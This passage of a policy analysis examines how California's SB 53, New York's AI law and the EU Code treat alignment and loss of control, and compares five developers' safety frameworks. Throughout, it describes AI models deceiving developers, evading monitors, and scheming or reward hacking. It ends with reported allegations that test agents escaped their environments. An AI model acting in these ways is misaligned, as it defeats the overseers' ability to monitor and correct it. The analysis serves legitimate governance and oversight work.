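Neither state law has equivalent planning duties. A developer must describe the thresholds it uses, but the laws don't require any of them to exceed what its models can already do. It must also describe how it applies mitigations based on the results of its assessments, which can only cover models that exist. Under both *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) and New York's law, the framework applies to a developer's "frontier models", meaning models already past the computing threshold.

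The best argument that the laws reach further ahead relies on their definition of catastrophic risk, which includes foreseeable risks from the "development" of a frontier model. Since both laws cover a company from the start of a large enough training run, it would be odd if its framework could omit the risk of a model escaping during training. A court could accept this argument. The framework would then have to cover a model that B is training now, but not a more capable one that B plans to start training in 2028.

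Many developers will probably include thresholds that no model has reached, because a safety plan is not much use without them. If B published such a threshold and later removed it, that would probably be a material modification, so B would have to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Readers could then see what B had removed, but B could avoid this disclosure by never publishing the threshold.

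New York also bars large developers from developing a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, a duty that applies before release. The statement only has to cover the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts. The rulemaking clause in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) does not limit additional reporting requirements to existing models, so the state's new AI office could perhaps add a question about future ones.

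### Models that only the company uses

The state laws reach furthest ahead through their duties on internal use. A company's best model may spend months writing code and running experiments before any customer sees it, and some models may never go on sale. Large frontier developers have these duties:

- **The decision to use a model:** The framework's item on adequacy applies before the developer uses a model "extensively internally", not only before release. Neither law defines "extensively".
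- **Managing the risk:** The framework's item on internal use has to cover "risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms".
- **Periodic summaries:** The developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies in writing. In New York the summaries go to the state's new AI office, which has to agree to any other schedule, according to the New York State Senate's text.
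- **Incidents:** The developer must report critical safety incidents, including those during internal use. One kind is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The normal deadline is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

Both states keep the periodic summaries confidential.

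The item on circumventing oversight is the closest that either law comes to alignment, because it concerns a model acting against the people supervising it. But a developer can still deal with it entirely through monitoring. Suppose Developer B finishes a model in March, has it run most of the company's experiments, and releases it in September. In June, B might send California this summary:

> We assessed the risk that the model could disable our logging while running experiments. Our monitors caught 98 of 100 test attempts. We judge the catastrophic risk from this use to be low.

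Developer A could send the same summary about a model with the same monitors. If B's monitors caught only 60 attempts in the next assessment, B could hardly use them again as its reason for calling the risk low. An official might then ask what else was keeping the model under control and learn that B had no alignment method, but by then the model would have been running B's experiments for months.

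The duty also depends on how often B makes assessments, since B only has to summarise "any" that it has made. B could propose a six-month schedule to California and argue that it was reasonable. At METR's central estimate, each summary would cover as much progress as previously took a full year. B would not have to publish the transparency report until it released the model in September, and would never have to publish one if it did not release the model.

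The Code has a similar gap. A signatory's framework has to take models in development into account, but the signatory does not have to submit a Model Report on a new model until it puts that model on the market. Until then, the AI Office might learn about the model only from the framework and from the plans in the previous model's report.

### Longer forecasts and guesswork

A developer could object that a longer horizon would mostly produce guesswork. After eleven weeks of access, METR still could not say whether progress over the past year had been 1.3 or 3 times as fast as before. It can also be hard to tell whether an existing model has reached a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already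 crossed the early warning threshold. If experts are this unsure about models they can test, a detailed plan for a system that might arrive in 2029 could be worth very little, and could do harm if officials relied on it.

This is a good objection to requiring exact dates or detailed designs. The Code already allows for it by accepting ranges and treating information about future developments as subject to change. The state laws also protect honest mistakes, because their ban on false or misleading statements exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

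The objection is much weaker when applied to questions about alignment methods. Developer B would have to guess when it will build a system whose work its staff cannot judge, but it knows whether it currently has a method for aligning such a system. Uncertainty about the date is also a reason to ask early, since Cotra considers METR's findings evidence that progress is faster than most outside forecasts predicted.

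The Code's duty to describe mitigations for each tier does not depend on when a model reaches that tier. The AI Office could issue guidance that an appropriate set of loss-of-control tiers includes one at which reviewers can no longer judge a model's work, and that developers should say which mitigations for that tier exist today. B could answer without forecasting anything, but it would have to admit that the main mitigation does not exist yet.

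## What developers' published frameworks say about alignment

By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI had all published frameworks that cover loss of control. Google and xAI name alignment techniques in theirs and OpenAI does not, but none of the three explains why its approach should keep working once people can no longer judge a model's outputs. Developer B could have published nearly everything these three wrote on the subject. Meta explains its position a little more in a footnote. Some of the most useful statements are in voluntary policies that Anthropic and OpenAI keep separate from their compliance documents.

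### Five frameworks and their legal status

The documents appeared over about seven months:

- Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework dates from December 2025. According to Anthropic, it covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and "AI sabotage and loss of control".
- Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* dates from 8 April 2026. Meta announced the section on loss of control as new.
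- Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from 17 April. Google DeepMind is Google's AI research division.
- OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* dates from 28 May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) presented it as an explanation of how its practices fit the new laws.
- xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) took effect on 30 June. It replaced xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), in which the company stated that it was complying with SB 53.

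The new rules have probably widened what such documents cover. In 2025 Papadatos complained that Meta's framework left out loss of control. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's voluntary policy, focuses on three areas of dangerous capability, which do not include loss of control. Both companies now treat loss of control as a separate category. The law may not be the only reason, since Meta has not signed the EU Code and links its new section to its models' growing abilities.

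Anthropic and OpenAI have each split their commitments between two documents. Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53 and other regulations, and keeps its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it thinks best practice should be. OpenAI designates its Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under California law and still maintains its Preparedness Framework.

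This split has legal consequences, because SB 53 penalises a large developer for failing to follow its own framework. If OpenAI broke a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, it could now argue that the promise was never part of the document the law enforces. OpenAI published the new document three months after a watchdog accused it of breaking SB 53, an accusation it disputed in a statement to Fortune (2026). The timing doesn't establish a motive, and Anthropic had separated its documents before the law even took effect. OpenAI also has an ordinary reason for the split, since it wants the voluntary policy to use its own definitions of catastrophic risk and to change as the science does.

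Google has kept to one document. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research organisation GovAI tentatively welcomes this and argues that the other two companies did not need to split theirs.

### Answers to the four questions

OpenAI, Google and xAI each describe their approach to mitigations in general terms, so their documents are easy to compare:

| Question | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
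|---|---|---|---|
| What kind of mitigation does it describe for loss of control? | Mostly monitoring and review | Access limits, monitoring, auditing and alignment training | Alignment training, oversight and testing |
| Does it name an alignment method? | No | Yes: "alignment training", as a safeguard it may use | Yes: "scalable model oversight" and training against deception |
| Does it explain why the method should hold when people cannot evaluate the outputs? | No | No | No |
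| Does it give evidence and limits? | No evidence, but it concedes that monitoring is unreliable at its highest tier | No evidence, but it plans to assess how effective its safeguards are | No evidence, but it describes the kinds of test it runs |
| Does it commit to a course of action if no method is ready? | It will not deploy a model while the risk is unacceptable | It requires a safety case at critical capability levels | It will not proceed with a model while the risk is unacceptable |

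The commitments in the last row apply to every kind of severe risk, and none mentions alignment. Each company decides for itself how much risk is acceptable.

### OpenAI's tier for models that monitors cannot catch

OpenAI divides loss of control into three tiers. A Tier 1 model can finish complex tasks, though not as well as a human expert, and it deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted situations. A Tier 2 model is about as good as an expert on long projects and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought. One of OpenAI's examples is a model that can hide flaws in software from expert reviewers.

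At Tier 3, the superhuman level, the model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring "cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control".

OpenAI deserves credit for publicly describing a tier this high, which the EU Code does not require. However, it calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory and says they may change substantially. Both OpenAI and the Code identify misalignment as a possible source of the risk.

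However, OpenAI does not list mitigations for each tier or say what it would do about a Tier 3 model. In the section on safety mitigations, it commits to using "appropriate" mitigations tailored to the model's capability and deployment. The techniques it names are threat intelligence, classifiers, automated detection, human review, investigations and expert advice, which it uses to find out whether a model needs further mitigations. Most of these are forms of monitoring, which by OpenAI's definition would be unreliable at Tier 3.

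If OpenAI finished a Tier 3 model next spring, its internal Safety Advisory Group would have to advise on whether the remaining risk was acceptable. Months of clean monitoring logs would be weak evidence, since a Tier 3 model could produce clean logs while evading control. The group might recommend running the model in isolation or restricting it to work that a computer can check. It might also consider evidence that training had given the model good aims, if OpenAI had any. The framework does not specify which of these OpenAI expects to rely on.

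If none of them was enough, OpenAI would not deploy the model. This is a real commitment, and a cautious company could honour it without an alignment method. But it depends on OpenAI's judgement of whether a model has reached a threshold, which the company describes as "a holistic judgment", and of whether the risk is acceptable, for which it publishes no figure.

OpenAI may give regulators more detail than it publishes. For EU purposes, this document is only the public summary of a longer Safety and Security Framework. The Code requires at least a high-level description of the mitigations needed at each tier, and METR's example framework contains one, so the AI Office may have a list that the public does not. In California, the public document is the framework itself, and SB 53 does not require a description of the mitigations needed at each tier.

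### Shared wording at xAI

Another developer could publish OpenAI's section on mitigations after changing the company's name, and xAI has done something close to this. A month after OpenAI published its framework, xAI wrote that it "implements appropriate safety mitigations to address the systemic risks stemming from our models", the same words that open OpenAI's section. Two sentences on how the companies weigh remaining risk are also identical, and xAI's introduction shares several phrases with Google's framework.

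Some of this overlap probably comes from the EU Code, which all three companies have signed at least in part. Using common language for common procedures is not improper, and it may help regulators compare companies. But the overlap is direct evidence that the general parts of a framework can be correct and complete without containing any information specific to the company.

xAI describes its approach to loss of control in its own words and more specifically than OpenAI does. It says its practice "centers around scalable model oversight", training against deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and testing AI agents in controlled environments. A reader with only these two documents might conclude that xAI was further ahead on alignment.

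xAI's phrase "scalable model oversight" is too broad. xAI does not say whether it means debate, amplification, reward modelling or something else, or which models oversee which others. It also does not say how often the oversight works, although success rates varied widely between tasks in the games that Engels and colleagues ran. Another developer could use the same phrase to describe a second chatbot that scores the first one's answers.

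xAI returns to the subject in a passage on mitigating loss of control, but the passage is mostly about why the risk is hard to specify. xAI describes the scenarios as speculative, including one in which a superintelligent system escapes its developers and harms the public. It argues that many of them assume dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, that it already tracks because people could misuse them. It also measures tendencies such as deception, and is working on more realistic tests.

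The argument about capabilities is reasonable for a weak model, because a system that cannot break into computers will have trouble copying itself onto them. But the argument fails once the model can hack, and elsewhere in the same framework xAI writes that frontier models are "already capable of highly advanced software engineering" and can give attackers meaningful help. The company then needs another reason to think its models will stay under control, and measuring their tendency to deceive does not fix any problems it finds.

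xAI also refers to "incidental alignment resulting from post-training". By this it means that its models tend to refuse malicious requests even when their training included no data specifically about safety. Refusing bad requests is part of alignment, but it concerns what a model does when a person asks for something harmful. It says little about what a very capable model would do when nobody had asked for anything of the kind.

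### Google's use of alignment in release decisions

Google writes that its safeguards for misalignment and AI research "may include measures such as limiting affordances, monitoring and escalation, auditing, and alignment training", so all four are optional. It does not explain any of them at length, and in a footnote it refers readers to a section of a research paper.

Google's framework is still more informative than it appears from the list, because Google considers alignment when deciding whether a model is safe enough to use. The framework defines a "tracked capability level" for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this level when it can discover and use details of its own deployment, and get around basic oversight, well enough that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Once a model reaches this level, Google periodically assesses the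 risk from misalignment, including in its own high-risk uses of the model.

Google can then accept the remaining risk if it concludes either that its mitigations, such as monitoring the model's chain of thought, have made the risk acceptable, or that the model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that would make it dangerous. The second is an argument that the model is trustworthy, which depends on alignment having worked.

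A model reaches this level partly by understanding its own situation, so it may be able to tell a test from real use. Good behaviour in tests would then be least reliable just when Google would want to rely on it. Developer A might offer other evidence, for instance from the model's internal computations, while Developer B would have only test results but could present them with the same confidence. Google does not specify what evidence would count. The GovAI post on version 3.1 also describes Google's definition of the level as "notably vague" and says it leaves unclear which evaluations would show that a model had reached it.

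Above the tracked level, Google defines two critical levels for AI research. A model reaches the first when people have used it to speed up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates. It reaches the second when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost. At this level, Google mentions "potentially superhuman AI systems" as a reason to protect the model's weights from theft. It recommends very strong security, and requires a safety case before it uses the model outside the company or for high-risk work inside it. Google can continue developing the model without the safety case or safeguards such as monitoring and alignment training, as long as it meets its security conditions.

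Google writes that "we cannot always anticipate" which mitigations will suit models beyond the current frontier, so it may choose them only when a model reaches the relevant level. This policy is sensible for the details of a filter or an access rule but riskier for alignment, because a method that takes two years to develop won't be ready in time if work starts only when a model reaches that level. Under this policy, Google could also publish the same framework whether or not it had an alignment method in reserve.

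The September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* revealed slightly more than version 3.1 does. It described Google's approach to misalignment as exploratory and set no criteria for accepting the risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reported that Google also defined a higher level of misalignment capability and stated that it was "actively researching approaches to addressing models" that reached it. A reader could infer that Google did not yet have an adequate approach. Version 3.1 replaces the earlier scheme with one tracked level and firmer rules on what Google does when a model reaches it, and its section on misalignment no longer includes the sentence about research.

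### Meta's footnote on losing control

Meta approaches loss of control through the means people have of preventing it. It identifies two failures that could lead to catastrophe:

- Meta can no longer evaluate its systems before deployment. This could happen because AI development outpaces the company's testing, or because a model that behaves well in tests behaves differently in use.
- Meta can no longer monitor its systems in operation. A model might disable its monitors, or learn to behave in ways that they do not flag.

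Meta lists capabilities that would make each failure possible, such as recognising an evaluation or interfering with oversight. It describes this area of threat modelling as immature and expects its approach to change.

In a footnote, Meta explains why it does not try to list the disasters that might follow a loss of control. It assumes that if people lost control of a system, the system would eventually stop behaving as intended and cause catastrophic harm. Meta says that, at this stage, it does "not consider it realistic to assume" that such a system would always perform as intended.

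This is the most revealing sentence about alignment in any of the frameworks. Meta's plan depends on people keeping control. A company that trusted its alignment method for superhuman systems could have argued instead that a well-aligned system would remain safe even if people could no longer correct it. The footnote doesn't prove that Meta has no method, because Developer A might also refuse to rely on its own research. Still, A would have to consider whether to endorse the sentence, which B could do immediately.

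Meta also commits to more than the other companies if safeguards are not ready. A model reaches Meta's "critical" threshold if, among other things, developing it further could substantially contribute to one of the threat scenarios. Meta would then continue development only after completing its risk assessments and validating safeguards that reduced the risk to a moderate level. For example, if a half-trained model could disable Meta's monitors, Meta would have to fix the problem before training it further. This commitment answers the fourth question better than a promise about deployment does, because a model could escape before release.

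Meta also makes several promises about disclosing alignment information. It promises to publish a model specification that covers accepting shutdown and not seeking power coercively, to test how well each model follows it, and to publish the results. It also says its reports will disclose changes in training that make a model's reasoning harder to interpret, and bad behaviour that training has encouraged, such as scheming or reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores a model).

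SB 53 does not directly require any of this, but it does require large developers to follow their own frameworks. If this document is the one Meta relies on in California, the attorney general could take action against Meta for breaking these promises. Supporters of the law can fairly call this a success because it turns a company's voluntary openness into a legal duty, although it gives other companies no reason to be as open.

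### Reports on individual models

A report on one model can include test results that a framework could not. For example, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) uses loss of control as one of its two main headings and assesses it by measuring the model's behavior. Readers learn more about an existing model's alignment from such measurements than from any statement of policy.

Readers learn less from published test results about a developer's alignment method than about its model's behaviour. Suppose a report shows that a model lied in 2% of test conversations, down from 6% for its predecessor. Two developers that trained their current models on human ratings could both publish those figures. The improvement might come from better training or from the model becoming better at recognising tests. In either case, readers would not learn what each developer plans to do when its staff can no longer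 recognise a lie.

Meta's reports show how a developer can report on a specific model without addressing alignment. In its evaluation report on Muse Spark 1.1, dated 9 July 2026, Meta (2026) rates the model's loss-of-control capabilities as "moderate or lower". Under Meta's framework, a model that reaches only the moderate threshold is safe for broad deployment without specific mitigations for the threat scenarios, so Meta did not need mitigations for loss of control to justify the release. In other risk areas, the model reached the "high" threshold before Meta applied mitigations, and Meta describes several layers of mitigation that reduced the remaining risk.

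The rating may well be right. It is based on what the model can do, and a model that cannot evade its monitors is less dangerous whatever its aims. But a developer can complete this part of the report without relying on alignment as long as it can show that its model is too weak to escape.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, the first under the new framework, also includes a profile of the model's general behaviour. Meta places this profile outside the catastrophic risks that the framework governs. The information most relevant to alignment therefore falls partly outside the formal risk assessment, and a company publishing only the legal minimum could omit much of it.

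When Meta or another developer rates the risk of loss of control as high before mitigation, its report will be more informative because the developer will have to explain what reduces the risk. The developer might still rely on isolation and monitoring, but readers would be able to see that.

### Scores for twelve frameworks

The study by Stelling and colleagues is the most detailed comparison of what these frameworks contain. The researchers, who included Campos and Papadatos, worked at SaferAI, which Campos founded. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They published all 780 scores, each with quotations and reasons.

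The median framework scored 18%. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and that of Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. A company that matched its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 51%. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from frameworks lacking practices that at least one company had already adopted.

For alignment, the relevant criteria concern what the researchers call assurance processes. These provide positive evidence that a model is safe when security and safeguards against misuse are not enough. They were the weakest part of how companies proposed to treat risk, with a median score of 6%. OpenAI scored highest, at 30%, and nine of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. The researchers looked at three things:

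| What they looked for | What they found |
|---|---|
| Plans to develop assurance processes for more capable systems | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each scored 25%, for stating an intention without details |
| Evidence that the processes would meet the company's own thresholds | OpenAI scored 50% for listing properties that safeguards should ensure; the other eleven scored 10% or less |
| The assumptions on which the processes depend | Google DeepMind scored 50% for acknowledging that there are some; eight companies scored 10% or less |

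The last row is close to the question of why a method should still work when people cannot evaluate the model's outputs. For example, a developer that relies on debate assumes that an honest debater can expose a dishonest one to a weaker judge. No company stated such assumptions for a specific process.

Stelling and colleagues conclude that mitigations for loss of control "remain vastly underdeveloped" and that companies typically describe open research directions instead. They also found that companies often promise to develop mitigations without specifying them in advance, and use phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions. Both practices make it hard to tell later whether a company has done what it promised.

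One limitation is that the study compares a young industry with some that have had decades of practice, and the researchers accept that low scores may be natural. They scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and some of the scoring required judgement. They also did not test the frameworks against SB 53 or the Code. A company could score 0% on assurance processes and still comply with SB 53, which does not require them.

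Like the AI Safety Index, the study could not credit Developer A for a method that A kept secret. Developer B might score higher than A if it wrote at length about the assumptions behind scalable oversight, even if it had never made scalable oversight work.

The study appeared in December 2025, before OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI published their 2026 frameworks. Some of those would probably score better on some criteria, since Meta now describes in detail how control could fail and Google has criteria for accepting the risk of misalignment. The change on mitigations is less encouraging, because the earlier documents at least described research directions and OpenAI's compliance framework does not.

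### Voluntary policies and compliance documents

Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI's Preparedness Framework the highest score for assurance processes because OpenAI set out five properties that safeguards against a misaligned model should ensure. One was that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. OpenAI also promised to "halt further development" at critical capability thresholds, although it did not say whether it would withdraw a model already in use.

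The Frontier Governance Framework contains neither the list of properties nor an explicit promise to halt development. OpenAI writes that it may approve a model for further development and internal use if the remaining risk is acceptable. This implies that it would otherwise withhold approval, which is weaker than a promise to halt. OpenAI says that the document is meant to meet "baseline legal requirements" and that the two frameworks together describe its practices.

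The compliance document adds the loss-of-control tiers and states that monitoring would be unreliable at the top tier, which describes a superhuman model. The EU Code requires tiers for loss of control, and is probably much of the reason for these additions. The other document describes some properties that would make a misaligned model less dangerous. A reader therefore has to combine the two documents, and neither explains how OpenAI would align the superhuman model.

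When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, it judged that the model had not crossed a particular capability threshold, but wrote in its voluntary material that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6. These reports are directly relevant to alignment because they assess the risk that a model will deliberately undermine the people using it.

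Anthropic has said publicly that it finds it harder each time to judge whether a model is below a threshold. SB 53 did not require this admission. The law requires a developer to summarise its risk assessments and their results, but not to say whether those judgements are getting harder. The admission also concerns how Anthropic measures a current model, and doesn't address whether it could align a superhuman one.

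Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* recommends what the whole industry would need to do to keep catastrophic risks low. These recommendations include a table that lists capability thresholds alongside the company's own planned mitigations. California law does not require plans of this kind. Anthropic says it wants to keep the policy focused on its most central measures, so it addresses differing legal requirements in separate documents.

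Anthropic has also proposed a federal law that would require frameworks to cover "harms from misaligned model autonomy". This would go further than SB 53, but Anthropic wants the law to avoid locking in "specific technical approaches". A developer would have to discuss the danger of misaligned models, but could do so entirely in terms of monitoring.

Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their voluntary commitments over time without a clear justification. The Anthropic policy they examined allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor had already developed equally dangerous capabilities without similar safeguards, on the reasoning that Anthropic would then be adding little risk. SB 53 requires a company to publish and justify material changes to its compliance framework, but not to a separate voluntary policy.

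This gives companies a reason to keep voluntary promises out of their enforceable frameworks. If OpenAI moved its promise to halt development into the Frontier Governance Framework, California could enforce it and readers would see any later change. But OpenAI would also face penalties for breaking the promise, which the law does not require it to make.

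## Who can read the disclosures and check them

Under the EU Code, officials can read nearly everything a developer files, while the public may see only a summary. In California and New York, officials and the public mostly read the same published documents, sometimes with passages blacked out. Neither arrangement puts much pressure on Developer B, which can comply without saying anything about an alignment method for superhuman systems, because a developer risks a penalty mainly for lying or breaking its own promises. None of the three sets of rules requires anyone to check whether B has such a method, though an outside evaluator working inside the company could easily find out.

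### Who receives each document

| Document | What officials see | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| EU framework | All of it | A summary, if the Code's conditions for publishing one apply |
| EU Model Report | All of it, except what national security laws require the developer to remove | A summary, on similar conditions |
| Detailed description of a model's mitigations (EU) | All of it, if the AI Office asks | Nothing |
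| State frameworks and transparency reports | The published version | The published version |
| Incident reports in California | All of it | Anonymised, combined information in a yearly report, starting in 2027 |

The AI Office may not learn how a company trained its model, the most relevant part of a Model Report, until three weeks after customers start using it. The Code of Practice by Samwald and colleagues lets a signatory deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. The company must still send an interim report without delay, but that report only has to explain why the risks are acceptable and describe material changes in the risk landscape. It can leave out the training method and the list of mitigations.

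The public has less right to see the disclosures. Signatories publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. A published summary of a Model Report has to include a high-level description of the mitigations, but a company doesn't have to publish one if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model.

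Article 78 of the AI Act also requires the AI Office to keep what it receives confidential. Suppose Developer B wrote in its framework that it had no way to align models at its highest tier. Officials could question B about this for months without customers, researchers or rival companies knowing. Confidentiality probably makes B more willing to admit this, so there is a trade-off between how candid a filing is and how many people can read it.

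State officials read the same published version of a framework as the public. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer to keep the unredacted text for five years but doesn't require the developer to send it to anyone. The attorney general would have to ask for it, probably during an investigation. Officials receive some confidential material, including incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use, but these concern existing models.

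### Redacting a method, or the lack of one

SB 53 lets developers make redactions that are necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows.

Developer A could almost certainly withhold the details of its method, since an unpublished training technique that competitors would like to copy is a typical trade secret. It would have more trouble justifying removing the method's general name. Researchers have written about debate for years, so A would lose little by disclosing that it uses debate, as long as it kept its training data and code private.

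If A redacted everything, its framework might read: "For models above Threshold 4, we use [training technique, withheld as a trade secret]." Readers would not know what the technique was, but they would know that A claimed to have one, which they would not learn if A never mentioned it.

Developer B could try to use a redaction to hide that it has no alignment method, but it would first have to write a sentence such as "we have no method" and then find a lawful reason to redact it. US trade secret law can protect negative results, such as the finding that an expensive technique does not work, so B might be able to justify withholding the details of a failed experiment. The bare fact that it has no method would be much harder to defend as a trade secret. B would also have to label the redaction. "Alignment technique" would be misleading, but "status of alignment research" might be accurate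 and would leave readers unable to tell whether the redacted text described a success or a failure.

B is unlikely to go to this trouble, because neither state law requires it to write the sentence in the first place.

### False claims, broken promises and silence

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. Large developers must also not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. Neither ban applies to a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. Large developers can also face penalties for failing to file a compliant document, report an incident or follow their own framework. Applied to Developer B, these rules would probably work as follows:

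| What Developer B publishes | Likely result in California |
|---|---|
| "We have a tested method for aligning superhuman systems", when it has none | A false statement |
| "We will train every model above Threshold 4 through debate", after which it trains one without debate | A breach of its own framework |
| "Our research has prepared us to align superhuman systems", when two people have worked on the problem for a month | Probably a misleading statement |
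| "We have no method for superhuman systems" | No violation |
| Nothing on the subject | No violation |

The good-faith exception can protect optimistic claims. Suppose B publishes its chief scientist's sincere belief that RLHF with AI assistance will work on superhuman systems. The attorney general would have to argue that the belief was unreasonable, which is difficult when experts disagree about nearly every method. The case would be stronger if B's own tests had shown that raters missed more errors as tasks got harder. The rule works well against invented experiments, but it is much less useful when a developer interprets real results too confidently.

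A true statement can still mislead if it leaves out something important. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), a securities case, the US Supreme Court held that a company does not break the main rule against misleading investors by saying nothing, but may break it by telling such a half-truth. Californian courts do not have to interpret SB 53 in the same way, but its ban also applies to statements. "We train our models to follow instructions" is true of B's current models and makes no claim about later ones, so it would be hard to call it a half-truth about superhuman systems.

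SB 53 bans every frontier developer from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but its penalty clause covers only large developers. A company that had raised billions from investors but had no revenue could describe a made-up alignment method without risking a penalty under SB 53, although the state might use its general laws on deceptive business practices against it.

European law is stricter once an official formally requests information. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider whose response is incorrect, incomplete or misleading. If the AI Office asked B how it planned to align models whose work its staff could not judge, B would risk a fine by leaving the subject out. The Office has already used its power to request information, including in the August 2026 requests and the November questions about models becoming harder to monitor.

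New York could achieve something similar for every large developer at once. If the new office in its Department of Financial Services used its rulemaking power to require a statement about alignment methods, a developer that omitted the statement would break the rule. Until then, New York's position is close to California's, except that New York's penalties for repeat violations are higher.

### What an employee could safely reveal

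Someone on B's staff knows whether the company has a method. SB 53's whistleblower protections apply to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

An engineer who runs B's monitors would clearly qualify. A researcher studying how to supervise future systems might not, because B could argue that the job was research and did not involve managing incidents. Contractors have an even weaker claim, because the definition refers to employees.

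A covered employee can go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Having no method for superhuman systems is not a violation. It might not pose a specific danger either, if the system that would need the method is two years away. The employee would have a better case if B were already training that system, or if B had published a claim that its staff knew to be false.

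Employees who meet these conditions have fairly strong protection. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to the person who raised the concern, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter. The law also leaves in place California's general whistleblower statute, which protects other employees who report violations, but none of these provisions protects an employee who goes to a newspaper.

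The Code describes a broader standard. It lists as one sign of a healthy risk culture that a signatory does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks acquired through work for the company. This could include contractors, and the information does not have to concern a violation or a specific danger. But non-retaliation is only one of several examples a signatory can follow, and employees who need firm legal protection would have to turn to the EU's separate whistleblower law.

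### The accusations against OpenAI

The first public accusation under SB 53 concerned safeguards against misalignment. In February 2026, OpenAI rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex a "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. At this level, the framework called for extra safeguards to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

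OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only when high cybersecurity risk coincided with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It called its wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the safety report released with the model. It also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on substitute tests and expert judgement. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already led public benchmarks for autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, disagreed that the wording was ambiguous.

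Outsiders could argue about this case because OpenAI had published a specific promise, which they could compare with what it reported about the model. OpenAI then had to explain the difference. If OpenAI had promised only "appropriate" safeguards in its framework, there would have been little to compare. The dispute was entirely about whether OpenAI was obliged to apply the safeguards, so nobody had to show whether they would have worked.

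*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes a broader complaint that the Midas Project made in September. OpenAI's new compliance framework says the company will assign each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. OpenAI then released a GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6, and GPT-6 Astra without publishing tiers for any of them. It did publish evaluations under its voluntary Preparedness Framework, but that framework has no category for loss of control. OpenAI said it was confident it was complying with SB 53, and that the compliance framework explains how its existing practices fit the regulations.

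This looks harder for OpenAI to answer than the February complaint. If OpenAI assigned the tiers privately, the summaries in its transparency reports may be incomplete. If it never assigned them, it may not have followed its framework. OpenAI could argue that its other evaluations served the same purpose under different headings, but this argument is least convincing for loss of control. Readers could have learned from a published tier whether OpenAI thought its monitors could still catch the model, but not what OpenAI would do once they could not.

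In February, the California attorney general's office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over its testing of experimental models. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models under strict control and constant oversight while ignoring or missing signs that AI agents had escaped the test environment. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

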